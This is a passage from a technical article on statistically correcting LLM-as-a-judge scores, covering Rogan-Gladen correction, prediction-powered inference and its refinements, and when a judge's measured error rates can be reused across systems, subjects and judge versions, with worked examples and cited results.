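Lee and colleagues extend the correction to rating scales. They replace sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to work that deserves each grade, and invert the table to recover the true spread of grades. They simulated 1,000 paper reviews on a six-point scale, with a judge that overused the middle. The judge gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers when 250 deserved it, and "strong reject" to 40 instead of 50. Correction with 200 labelled papers changed these counts to 265 and 54. This method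 can correct a judge that pulls scores towards the average, which subtracting a constant can't do. But the table has many more entries to estimate, so each rare grade needs enough labelled examples.

### Why a weak judge leaves so much uncertainty

On long answers, the pass rate rises only from 50% to 90% as true accuracy goes from 0 to 100%. Each point of pass rate therefore corresponds to 2.5 points of accuracy, and the correction multiplies any error in the inputs by the same factor, 1/J. Variance is a squared quantity, so it grows by 1/J², which is 1.4 for short answers and 6.25 for long ones. For the lenient judges of student feedback, whose J is about 0.21, it is 23.

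Suppose the judge happens to catch four more of the 80 wrong answers in the calibration set than it normally would, so the evaluator overestimates its specificity. On short answers, the estimate is 0.95 instead of 0.90, and the corrected accuracy is 62.2% instead of 60%. On long answers, the estimate is 0.55 instead of 0.50, and the corrected accuracy is 64.4% instead of 60%. The error in corrected accuracy is twice as large on long answers, where the number of wrong answers caught typically varies by more than four through chance alone.

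The full formula for the variance has three sources of error, all divided by J²:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + a² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the pass rate on n cases, a is the accuracy, sp and se are specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set. Running the judge on more cases shrinks only the p(1 − p)/n term, not the errors in the estimated specificity and sensitivity.

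With 200 labelled long answers, 120 right and 80 wrong, and a very large number of verdicts, the terms in the bracket add up to 0 + 0.00050 + 0.00027 = 0.00077. Dividing by 0.16 gives 0.0048, which corresponds to a 95% margin of error of 13.6 percentage points. Ignoring the judge and reporting the share of right answers among the 200 would give a margin of 6.8 points. On short answers, the correction does better than the labels alone, with a margin of 4.1 points.

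Lee and colleagues derived a condition for the corrected judge to win this comparison. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the system is right half the time, both must be at least about 0.85. They checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models. None met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, so whether using the same judge saves or wastes labels can depend on the task.

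The correction removed the bias. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena and a tenth of the comparisons used for calibration, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

### What the formula takes for granted

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, and that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the answers under test. They justify this by noting that evaluators use the same judge and prompt for both sets. They also list ways the assumption can fail, such as when an answer's length or style affects the verdict. Both affected the verdicts of the judges in the previous section.

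A correction that ignores such an effect can make a comparison between systems less accurate. The two equally accurate systems in the earlier example had pass rates of 62.3% and 72.7% because one wrote mostly short answers and the other mostly long ones. Correcting both with the pooled error rates (sensitivity 0.925, specificity 0.70, J 0.625) gives 51.7% and 68.3%. The false gap grows from about 10 points to almost 17 because the formula divides it by J.

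Lee and colleagues suggest using separate rates for short and long answers. The evaluator corrects each pass rate and averages the results, which gives 60% for both systems. However, every condition now needs its own calibration labels, and the evaluator has to know which conditions matter.

If the assumption holds, the share of right answers can differ between the calibration set and the test without biasing the Rogan-Gladen estimate. This matters because an evaluator may label a calibration set only once, or deliberately fill it with mistakes to see how the judge handles them. Lee and colleagues simulated a system that was right 50% of the time and varied the share of right answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they tried, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

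### Measuring the average error directly

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the judge's average on all cases and adds the average difference between the human label and the verdict on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's average on all cases + average of (human label − verdict) on labelled cases

Suppose 200 of the long answers have human labels, with a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0. Humans pass 120 of them and the judge passes 148, so the average difference between the human and judge scores is (120 − 148) / 200 = −0.14. If the judge's pass rate on all long answers is 0.74, the corrected pass rate is 0.74 − 0.14 = 0.60.

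The evaluator wants the average human label, which equals the judge's average verdict plus the average of label minus verdict. The judge can score any number of cases to get the average verdict, and a random sample of human-labelled cases gives an unbiased estimate of the average difference.

The method doesn't assume that errors depend only on correctness. The judge may be lenient on long answers, harsh on short ones or biased in ways nobody has thought of, and the difference will still be right on average. The method also works unchanged for numerical scores. However, the labelled cases must be a random sample of the cases under test. If the evaluator instead labelled long answers from a system that is right 90% of the time, the judge would pass 86% of them and the difference would be +0.04. Adding that to 0.74 would give an estimate of 78% for a system that is right 60% of the time.

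PPI gains precision only when the judge usually agrees with the humans. On short answers they disagree 7% of the time, so the difference between the judge's verdict and the human label is nearly always 0, and a small sample is enough to estimate its average well. On long answers they disagree 26% of the time, and the difference varies from case to case about as much as the human labels do. With 200 labels, the margin of error on long answers is therefore 6.8 points with or without the judge.

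### How much weight the judge deserves

PPI++, a refinement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, also from 2023, lets the evaluator rely on the judge only partly. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for luck in choosing which cases to label:

estimate = average human label + w × (judge's average on all cases − judge's average on labelled cases)

If the judge passes 76% of the labelled long answers but 74% of the whole pool, the labelled ones were probably slightly easier than average, and the estimate should come down. The weight w determines by how much. At w = 0 the judge's scores have no effect, and w = 1 gives the original PPI estimate. The estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen in advance.

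The best weight is the one that leaves the least variance. If the pool is very large, the judge's average on it is almost exact, so the uncertainty comes from the labelled cases alone. For each of them, the variance of (human label − w × verdict) is

a(1 − a) − 2w × a(1 − a)J + w² × p(1 − p)

where a is the accuracy and p is the pass rate, as before. The middle term contains J because J measures how closely verdicts follow the human labels. This expression is smallest at

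w = a(1 − a)J / [p(1 − p)]

and putting that weight back in leaves a variance of a(1 − a) × (1 − wJ). Without the judge it would be a(1 − a). One human label is therefore worth 1/(1 − wJ) labels used alone.

Short answers: w = 0.24 × 0.85 / (0.61 × 0.39) = 0.857, so one label is worth 1 / (1 − 0.857 × 0.85) = 3.7

Long answers: w = 0.24 × 0.40 / (0.74 × 0.26) = 0.499, so one label is worth 1 / (1 − 0.499 × 0.40) = 1.25

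Each weight is the percentage of passed answers that are right minus the percentage of failed answers that are right. For long answers, 73% of those the judge passes are right and 23% of those it fails are right, so the weight is 50 percentage points. If a sample has one more passed long answer and one fewer failed one, the evaluator should expect only half an extra right answer. For short answers, the percentages are 93% and 8%.

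The table compares the methods for 200 labels and a very large pool.

| Method | Margin of error, short answers | One label is worth | Margin of error, long answers | One label is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 6.8 points | 1 | 6.8 points | 1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.1 points | 2.7 | 13.6 points | 0.25 |
| PPI | 3.7 points | 3.4 | 6.8 points | 1.0 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 3.5 points | 3.7 | 6.1 points | 1.25 |

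Real pools are smaller. With 200 labelled answers and 800 unlabelled ones, each label combined with the judge's verdicts is as informative as 2.4 labels alone on short answers and 1.19 on long ones. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a reference label cost about 16 times as much as a judge score, so 1,000 verdicts would cost as much as 62 labels. On long answers, 200 labels plus the verdicts are as informative as 238 labels alone, but the same money would have bought 262, so the evaluator would do better without the judge. On short answers, the same combination is as informative as 480 labels alone, which makes the judge well worth its cost.

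An evaluator doesn't know the best weight in advance and has to estimate it, usually from the same labels. This adds little error when there are hundreds of labels, but with only 20 or 30 the estimated weight may be far off, and the usual confidence intervals, which assume large samples, become less reliable.

### A separate weight for each condition

A single weight is a compromise if the judge is good in one condition and poor in another. For an equal mix of short and long answers, the best single weight is 0.68, so the judge counts too little on short answers and too much on long ones. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, avoid this by dividing the cases into groups, called strata, before labelling. They draw a random sample from each stratum, compute a PPI++ estimate for each one with its own weight, and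 average the estimates in proportion to each stratum's share of the cases.

In the running example, stratifying raises the value of a label from 1.75 to 1.87 if both strata get the same number of labels, and to 2.0 if long answers get more. The gain is small because the system is equally accurate in both strata. If its accuracy also differed between them, stratifying would have the added benefit of removing the chance of drawing too many easy cases.

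The researchers tested the method on three real datasets and measured how much narrower the confidence intervals became than with human labels alone.

| Dataset | Question for the human raters | Reduction with PPI++ | Reduction with strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse | Does the source fully support the summary? | 10% | 20% |
| AttributedQA | Is the answer correct and supported by the linked document? | 20% | 30% |
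| Galaxy | Is the galaxy in this image a spiral? | 25% | 35% |

These were the largest improvements over PPI++, and they varied with the number of labels. On Seahorse, 300 human ratings with strata gave about the same precision as 600 human ratings without the automated rater.

The researchers formed ten strata from the automated rater's own scores, not from subject or length, because a rater's reliability often differs between high and low scores. An evaluator can do this on any dataset without deciding which features of a case matter. In simulations with two strata where the rater had different biases, stratifying helped a lot, while a single weight was barely better than using human labels alone. When the strata were alike, stratifying made no difference. Stratifying requires fixing the strata in advance, and an existing calibration set may not fit them.

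### The two families compared

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a higher variance than PPI unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest possible variance for pass-or-fail verdicts. Maximum likelihood, which finds the accuracy and error rates that best explain all the data, matches that variance in large samples.

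In their simulations, each with 2,000 cases and human labels for 1% to 10% of them, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. With only 20 labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased, because a calibration set that small may contain only two or three right answers, or only two or three wrong ones.

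The researchers also compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models on 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes per pair. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, treated a random tenth of the votes as the calibration set, and repeated this 1,000 times. The intervals below were designed to contain the true win rate 90% of the time.

| Method | Average width of interval (percentage points) | How often it contained the true win rate |
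|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | not comparable | from 0% to nearly always |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 | 100% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 | slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 | about 90% |

An interval 76 points wide barely narrows the range of possible win rates. The uncorrected score did well only where the judge's errors happened to cancel out, as they did for GPT-5.2 on one pair.

PPI++ clearly does best in this table, and it protects against a bad judge much better than Rogan-Gladen does, but human labels alone would probably have done as well. By the standard formula, 41 to 49 human votes give an interval 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. The judges were too uninformative for PPI++ to add much. Their J was between 0.14 and 0.46 on these comparisons, so a human label used with PPI++ is worth at most about 1.3 labels used alone, and estimating the judge's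 weight from so few votes can cancel a gain of that size.

All of these comparisons used labelled cases drawn at random from the cases under test, which suits PPI. A summary for the conference version of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes the PPI approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports an exception. Its own method, which converts a judge's numerical score into a probability of being correct, needed fewer labels than Rogan-Gladen. But when the share of right answers in the calibration set was 30% or 70% instead of matching the test, the method's estimate was 14 points too high or too low. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was off by less than 1 point on average.

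The choice therefore depends on where the labels come from. An evaluator who can label a random sample of the answers under test should use PPI++, with strata if the judge's reliability varies. Rogan-Gladen makes sense when the calibration set has a different share of right answers than the answers under test, the judge is good, and its error rates are likely to be the same in both sets.

A single weight may not be enough to correct numerical scores. If work a judge scores 4 is much better than work it scores 3, but work it scores 3 is hardly better than work it scores 2, the relation between judge and human scores is curved. In that case, Chen, Lu and colleagues got the narrowest intervals by estimating the average human score for each judge score separately, or by fitting a smooth curve.

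### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

The value of a label falls as the systems under test improve, even if the judge stays the same. On short answers, one label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth 3.7 labels alone when the system is right 60% of the time, 2.3 at 90% and 1.7 at 95%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased correction can make one label worth more than two if the judge agrees with the reference labels no more often than the system is right. This holds however many verdicts the judge supplies.

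The proof for a judge that is better than guessing follows from the formula for the value of a label:

1. If agreement is no higher than the system's accuracy, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system.
2. The judge's mistakes are the right answers it fails and the wrong answers it passes. The system's mistakes are the wrong answers, some of which the judge passes and some of which it fails.
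3. Removing the wrong answers that the judge passes from both counts shows that the judge fails at least as many right answers as wrong ones. So at least half of the answers it fails are right.
4. The best weight is the share of right answers among those passed minus the share among those failed. It can't exceed 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
5. J can't exceed 1, so wJ is at most 0.5 and the value of a label is at most 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

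For instance, if the system is right on 1,900 of 2,000 short answers, the judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, fails 95 of the right answers and 90 of the 100 wrong ones. A failed answer is therefore more likely to be right than wrong, even though the judge grades most right answers and most wrong answers correctly.

The theorem applies when both the label and the verdict are pass or fail and the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time. It also requires that the labelled cases be a random sample from the system under test, and that the correction use only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions. The researchers proved a similar limit for PPI when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict. They also found that high agreement does not guarantee any saving, even when the judge's average error is zero.

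In practice, the savings were often smaller than the limit allows. The researchers used language models to grade other models on MMLU, the collection of exam questions, and GPT-4 to compare answers on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, each label combined with the judge's verdicts was worth less than two labels alone, except when the best models of the time graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Those judges are now old, but the theorem applies to any judge. A stronger judge can exceed the limit only if it makes clearly fewer mistakes than the systems it grades, which are also getting stronger.

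Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit doubles to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system. In general, the limit is two divided by the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the system's, so it depends on whether grading is easier than answering. A verified answer key can make grading much easier, but a judge of long scientific reports doesn't have one. Stratifying might also help, but in the paper's experiments it rarely made one label worth more than two labels in ordinary stratified sampling.

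### Corrections that need no labels for the new system

The limit applies when an evaluator's only information about the judge's errors comes from the labels for this system. Some corrections use other information instead, but they require stronger assumptions.

An early example is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, when the leading judges strongly preferred long answers. AlpacaEval reports how often a judge prefers a system's answers to those of a baseline model. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, then used it to estimate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. This method needs no human labels, but it treats the whole effect of length as bias, so a system loses credit if its longer answers are more useful. It also doesn't correct any other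 bias. Dorner and colleagues call such adjustments an important first step but doubt that anyone can list and correct all of a judge's biases by hand.

Another approach is to learn the judges' error rates from systems that people have already graded. Jain and colleagues at the National University of Singapore did this in their study of feedback on faulty student programs. The 14 judges had also written the feedback, which covered 366 programs, and people graded the feedback from six of them. AICET's project page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, gives the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback for several ways of combining the judges.

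| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Before combining the judges | 17.6% |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8% |
| Veto by at least 4 of 14 judges | 2.8% |
| Regression on five human-graded systems | 1.2% |

The majority vote failed because the judges shared the same leniency. If each judge independently caught a quarter of the invalid feedback, at least eight of the 14 would flag only about 1% of it. A veto that needs only four judges would flag 48%. If each judge also accepted 96% of valid feedback, the veto would wrongly flag about 0.2% of it. Real judges' errors overlap, so these figures only illustrate why a veto works better. The veto was also less affected by the roughly 10% of verdicts that were missing or malformed.

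The regression builds on the linear relationship behind the Rogan-Gladen formula, in which a judge's pass rate rises with a system's true accuracy. The evaluator estimates each judge's line from systems with known accuracy, then uses the pass rates from all 14 judges together to estimate a new system's accuracy. With only one human-graded system, the regression beat every voting method, and adding more graded systems reduced the error further. Labeling five systems took about 200 hours of work, but evaluating a new system requires no further labels.

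This result is promising, but the test was narrow. Each calibration used five of the six graded systems, leaving only one to check the estimate. All of the feedback concerned the same 366 programs, so the judges faced no new subject or type of question. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so an error of 1.2 percentage points is about a sixth of the rate the evaluator wants to measure. The method also depends on the judges making the same errors on the new system as on the old ones, which Dorner and colleagues refuse to assume.

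## When can a measured bias profile be reused?

A measured bias profile can be reused only while the judge's error rates within each condition stay the same. Reference labels are expensive, so evaluators will want to reuse a profile for new systems, other subjects or later answers. But researchers have found that these error rates can change between systems, between subjects and between versions of the same judge. When they do, correcting a score with the old profile can leave it further from the truth than the uncorrected score, and evaluators usually can't detect the change from the new verdicts alone.

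### Two failures in the running example

In the earlier example, 60% of the system's answers are right, whether they are short or long. The judge passes 61% of the short answers and 74% of the long ones. An evaluator who measures the judge on an equal mix of the two gets a sensitivity of 0.925 and a specificity of 0.70, but 90% of the new cases are long.

Pass rate: 0.10 × 0.61 + 0.90 × 0.74 = 0.727

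Corrected accuracy: (0.727 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.625 = 0.683

The corrected score is 68% instead of 60% because the mix of cases has changed. As before, correcting short and long answers separately solves this and requires no new labels.

Separate rates for right and wrong answers don't help if the new system makes different kinds of mistakes. Suppose it is also right on 60% of long answers, but its mistakes are easier to spot. The judge still passes 90% of the right long answers, but it now rejects 80% of the wrong ones instead of 50%.

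Pass rate: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62

"Corrected" accuracy: (0.62 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.40 = 0.30

The raw score was 2 points too high, and the corrected one is 30 points too low. The correction failed because the judge did better on this system. The formula still uses the old rate, at which the judge passes half of all wrong answers, so when fewer answers pass, it gives a lower estimate of how many were right. The verdicts alone aren't enough to detect the problem, since a system that was right only 30% of the time would also have a 62% pass rate under the old error rates.

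### Borrowing error rates from another system

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error for the Rogan-Gladen correction, the formula used above:

error = [accuracy × change in sensitivity − (1 − accuracy) × change in specificity] / old J

The changes are measured from the old system, whose labels supplied the error rates, to the new one. In the example, the error is (0.60 × 0 − 0.40 × 0.30) / 0.40 = −0.30. If the old system's J were 0.85 instead of 0.40, the same change would produce an error of about −0.14.

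The formula also shows that a system's accuracy determines which changes in the judge matter most. If the new system were right 90% of the time, the same rise in specificity would lower the estimate by only 7.5 points. But a fall of just 0.05 in sensitivity would lower it by 11, because nearly all the answers would be right.

PPI++ doesn't avoid this problem, because labels from an old system can't show how accurate the judge is on a new one. Fiedler proves that PPI++ with borrowed labels is unbiased only if the judge's weight is 1/J, which makes it the Rogan-Gladen correction. On long answers the weight would have to be 2.5, whereas the best weight with the new system's own labels is about 0.5.

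Fiedler simulated two systems whose true accuracies were 5 points apart. The judge's J was 0.3 on one system and ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 on the other. Correcting both systems' verdicts with one shared set of error rates made the comparison more biased as the two J values grew further apart. At 0.3 and 0.6, this correction was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with labels from each system performed well throughout.

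The results were less favorable on real data, which consisted of responses by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. Fiedler removed the final answer from each response, and a judge decided whether the remaining reasoning led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the answer key, and a third of the questions formed the calibration set. To imitate a team that has labels for its current system but none for a challenger, Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores.

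The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Subject | J on Gemma / Qwen | True lead | Raw verdicts | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | PPI++ with labels for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Maths | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
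| Law | 0.14 / 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
| Engineering | 0.34 / 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

In biology, Gemma was the better system, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval nowhere near zero. The judge had passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low on both, at 0.395 for Qwen and 0.348 for Gemma. Applying Qwen's rates to Gemma's pass rate of 69.9% gives

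(0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / (0.988 + 0.395 − 1) = 0.094 / 0.383 = 0.245

for a system that was right 76.6% of the time.

Some of the difference between the systems may come from the set-up. A system can pick the right letter after poor reasoning, and a judge that rejects the reasoning is then marked wrong. The judge may also have recognized right answers more easily when the system stated them earlier in the response. Evaluators face similar complications in practice, though, since systems differ in how they explain their answers.

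PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but overstated its lead. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so PPI++ gave the judge almost no weight and relied on the labelled questions, which probably happened to suit Gemma better than the rest did. It still did far better than the shared correction. Both methods used the same number of labels, but for PPI++ the evaluator labelled half as many questions for each system instead of labelling only Qwen's answers.

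### Why the warning signs can fail

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. In biology, these figures would have been a clear warning, because the judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers and J differed by 0.29 between the two systems, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.46.

In maths, the same checks looked reassuring because J was moderate for both systems and the interval for the difference included zero. The systems were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points. With a stronger judge, Gemma 4 31B, J was 0.64 and 0.67 for the two systems, and the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points (interval 1.0 to 10.6).

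One reason is that J adds sensitivity and specificity, which can move in opposite directions. If the judge's sensitivity on long answers falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and its specificity rises from 0.50 to 0.60, J stays at 0.40. But correcting the judge's results with the old rates would then give an accuracy estimate of 35% for a system that is right 60% of the time.

Something like this happened in engineering. Mistral Large recognized Gemma's right answers 5.5 points more often than Qwen's but caught Gemma's mistakes 15.9 points less often. The difference in specificity was statistically significant, but the difference in J was not. Both differences inflated Gemma's score, so its true lead of 1.2 points over Qwen was measured as 20.8.

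It is therefore safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately. In maths, this would have revealed a significant 6-point difference in Mistral Large's sensitivity. It would have missed the problem with Gemma 4 31B, whose sensitivity differed by 4.1 points and specificity by 1.1. Neither difference was significant with 430 labelled questions, but by Fiedler's formula, they together lower Gemma 3's corrected score by about 5 points, which can be enough to change which of several nearly tied systems wins.

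The raw verdicts were no safer. In law, they gave a lead close to the true one only because Mistral Large overrated both systems by about the same amount.

### Testing a borrowed correction

Instead of checking each error rate, an evaluator can check the corrected score itself. *Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes a test for each new system, time period or group of users:

1. Use labels from the old setting to learn what reference score to expect for each judge score.
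2. Apply this conversion to the new system's answers.
3. Obtain reference labels for a small random sample of those answers.
4. Subtract the expected score from the reference score in each case. The result is the residual.
5. Test whether the average residual is zero.

If it isn't, the borrowed conversion gives the wrong average for this system, whatever the cause. For example, among the old system's long answers, 73% of those that passed and 23% of those that failed were right, so the conversion counts each pass as 0.73 of a right answer and each fail as 0.23. The table compares this conversion with the Rogan-Gladen correction for two new systems.

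| | Same judge errors, but the new system is right 90% of the time | New system is right 60% of the time, but its mistakes are easier to spot |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Raw pass rate | 86% | 62% |
| Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates | 90% | 30% |
| Conversion learned on the old system | 66% | 54% |
| Average residual of the conversion | +24 points | +6 points |

Each borrowed correction fails badly in one column. Rogan-Gladen still works when the new system is more accurate than the old one, but not when the judge's errors change. The conversion is much less sensitive to changes in the judge's errors, but it fails when the new system is much more accurate. An evaluator doesn't know in advance which change to expect, but a test of the average residual can detect both.

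The researchers tried the test on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. They learned the conversion on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, then applied it to four other systems: the same model with a different random seed, one with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and one that gave deliberately unhelpful answers.

The first three systems passed, but the unhelpful one failed. Its average residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the conversion had overrated it by almost a third of the scale. All the systems had answered the same prompts, so a change in the questions can't explain the failure. A likely explanation is that few of the ordinary answers used for the conversion were as bad as the unhelpful system's. That system still came last, so the error didn't change the ranking.

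Three of the four systems passed, but all three were Llama models and one was a copy of the system that supplied the labels, which weakens the evidence for reuse. Fiedler found much larger differences between Gemma and Qwen, which come from different developers.

The reference labels also came from GPT-5, so the test shows only that the converted scores matched GPT-5's on average. Human graders might have disagreed with both. If GPT-5 and the cheaper judge overrate the same kind of answer, the residuals are zero and the test passes. A smaller experiment on computer code avoided this problem because running the programs showed whether they worked. There, GPT-4o-mini graded its own programs and failed the test, with an average residual of −0.065.

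The average residual can be zero even when the conversion is biased, because errors can cancel. If the conversion underrates short answers by 10 points and overrates long ones by 10, an equal mix passes the test. The paper suggests also checking the residuals in ten bands of the expected score, but this would reveal the problem only if short and long answers tended to fall in different bands. Grouping the residuals by length would reveal it more directly. The test can also miss a real error when the sample is small, so a pass is more convincing when the confidence interval is narrow.

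After a failure, the evaluator can add the average residual to the score, as in prediction-powered inference. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends learning a new conversion or reporting no absolute score instead, because adding a constant corrects only the average.

### Moving to another subject

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether evaluators can use the difficulty of a new subject to tell if an old calibration still applies. If systems get about as many answers right in chemistry as in biology, the judge's scores might mean the same thing in both. The judges in the study report a probability that an answer is right. Such a judge is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right.

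Equal accuracy is not enough, as an example from their proofs shows. In it, a judge gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75.

| | Share right among answers scored 0.25 | Share right among answers scored 0.75 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old subject | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| New subject A | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| New subject B | 75% | 25% | 50% |

Both new subjects have the same accuracy as the old one, and the judge gives the same scores in all three. Its probabilities are exactly right in subject A but wrong by 50 percentage points on every answer in subject B, where someone who trusted them would prefer the worse half of the answers.

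Real subjects are unlikely to be this extreme, but the difference in accuracy was a poor guide in practice too. The researchers used eight tasks, including school maths, computer code, summaries and yes-or-no questions. They adjusted each judge's probabilities on one task and applied the adjustment to another, making 1,176 transfers. In the main set of 448, the difference in accuracy correlated only weakly (0.25) with how badly the transfer went, and the interval included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Measuring the difference also requires labels from the new task, which the evaluator could use to adjust the judge directly.

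### Why unlabelled cases aren't enough

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method is guaranteed to repair the calibration in a new subject from judge scores alone, although those scores cost little to collect. Suppose the method's inputs, including the judge's score, are identical for every case in the new subject. The data would be the same whether 25% or 75% of the answers were right, so the method must report the same probability either way. That probability will be wrong by at least 25 points in one of the two situations. The 62% pass rate in the running example is ambiguous in the same way, since it is consistent with an accuracy of 30% under the old error rates and 60% under the new ones.

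The proof allows for repairs that rely on a further assumption. If an answer of a given kind is equally likely to be right in both settings, and the old cases include every kind that occurs in the new ones, the evaluator can give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. This worked on artificial data. It made no difference on the real tasks because no old cases resembled the new ones. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly which task each question came from.

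A borrowed adjustment made the judge's probabilities worse in 34% of transfers. Adding a step that uses the judge's unlabelled scores to estimate how the share of right answers has changed raised that figure to 49%.

### What 16 local labels can do

Afrin and Shihab compared borrowed adjustments, based on 24 labels from another task, with adjustments based on 16 labels from the new one. Temperature scaling has one setting, which moves every probability towards or away from 0.5. Platt scaling has a second setting that can also shift all the probabilities up or down. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

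| | 24 labels from another task | 16 labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling: average change in Brier score | −0.147 | −0.171 |
| Temperature scaling: transfers with a worse score | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling: average change in Brier score | −0.052 | −0.136 |
| Platt scaling: transfers with a worse score | 34% | 12% |

Local labels did better with both methods. The advantage was small for temperature scaling, where the intervals overlap heavily, and much larger for Platt scaling. The paper's summary overstates the benefit of local labels by comparing 9% with 34%, two figures that come from different methods.

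A flexible adjustment is riskier to reuse on a new task than a simple one. Temperature scaling corrects only for overly extreme probabilities, and the size of that error may be similar from task to task. Platt scaling also adjusts for the share of right answers in the old task, which may be different in the new one.

Before any adjustment, the judges' average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 0.5 every time. The best method reduced the average to about 0.243, barely better than always answering 0.5. Most of these gains may have come from making very overconfident judges less confident.

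The eight judges in this comparison had 1 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Four newer judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a better score of 0.299. Borrowed Platt scaling worsened their score in 55% of transfers, but 16 local labels still improved it by 0.118 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Borrowed Platt scaling worsened its score by 0.052, and local labels improved it by 0.052. Borrowed corrections may do more harm to better judges, but with one large model and 40 questions per task, this evidence is only suggestive.

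The reference labels also have weaknesses. For summaries and questions about common misconceptions, the researchers based the labels on word overlap with a reference text and used a small language model to decide borderline cases. The relation between the accuracy gap and the outcome was similar without those two tasks.

Sixteen labels were enough here because the evaluator needed to estimate only one or two numbers, but measuring sensitivity and specificity in a new subject would take far more.

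### Replacing the judge

The judge can change as well as the cases. Providers retire old models, as Jones and colleagues found with GPT-4.5, so an evaluator can't always keep the judge whose errors they measured.

A newer judge isn't always more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive versions of MiniMax M2 on the same answers. Across three sets of pairwise comparisons, accuracy improved reliably between neighbouring models only from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size, and only on two of the sets. No MiniMax update changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points. The newest MiniMax judge changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, at least as high a rate as any earlier version.

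Switching to a better judge can still make an old bias profile useless. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals, adapted from submissions to machine-learning conferences. They measured how far scores shifted on average, in standard deviations (SD), and how many of the top 30% of proposals lost their place. Some proposals lose their place whenever a judge scores them again, so the last column shows the turnover beyond that.

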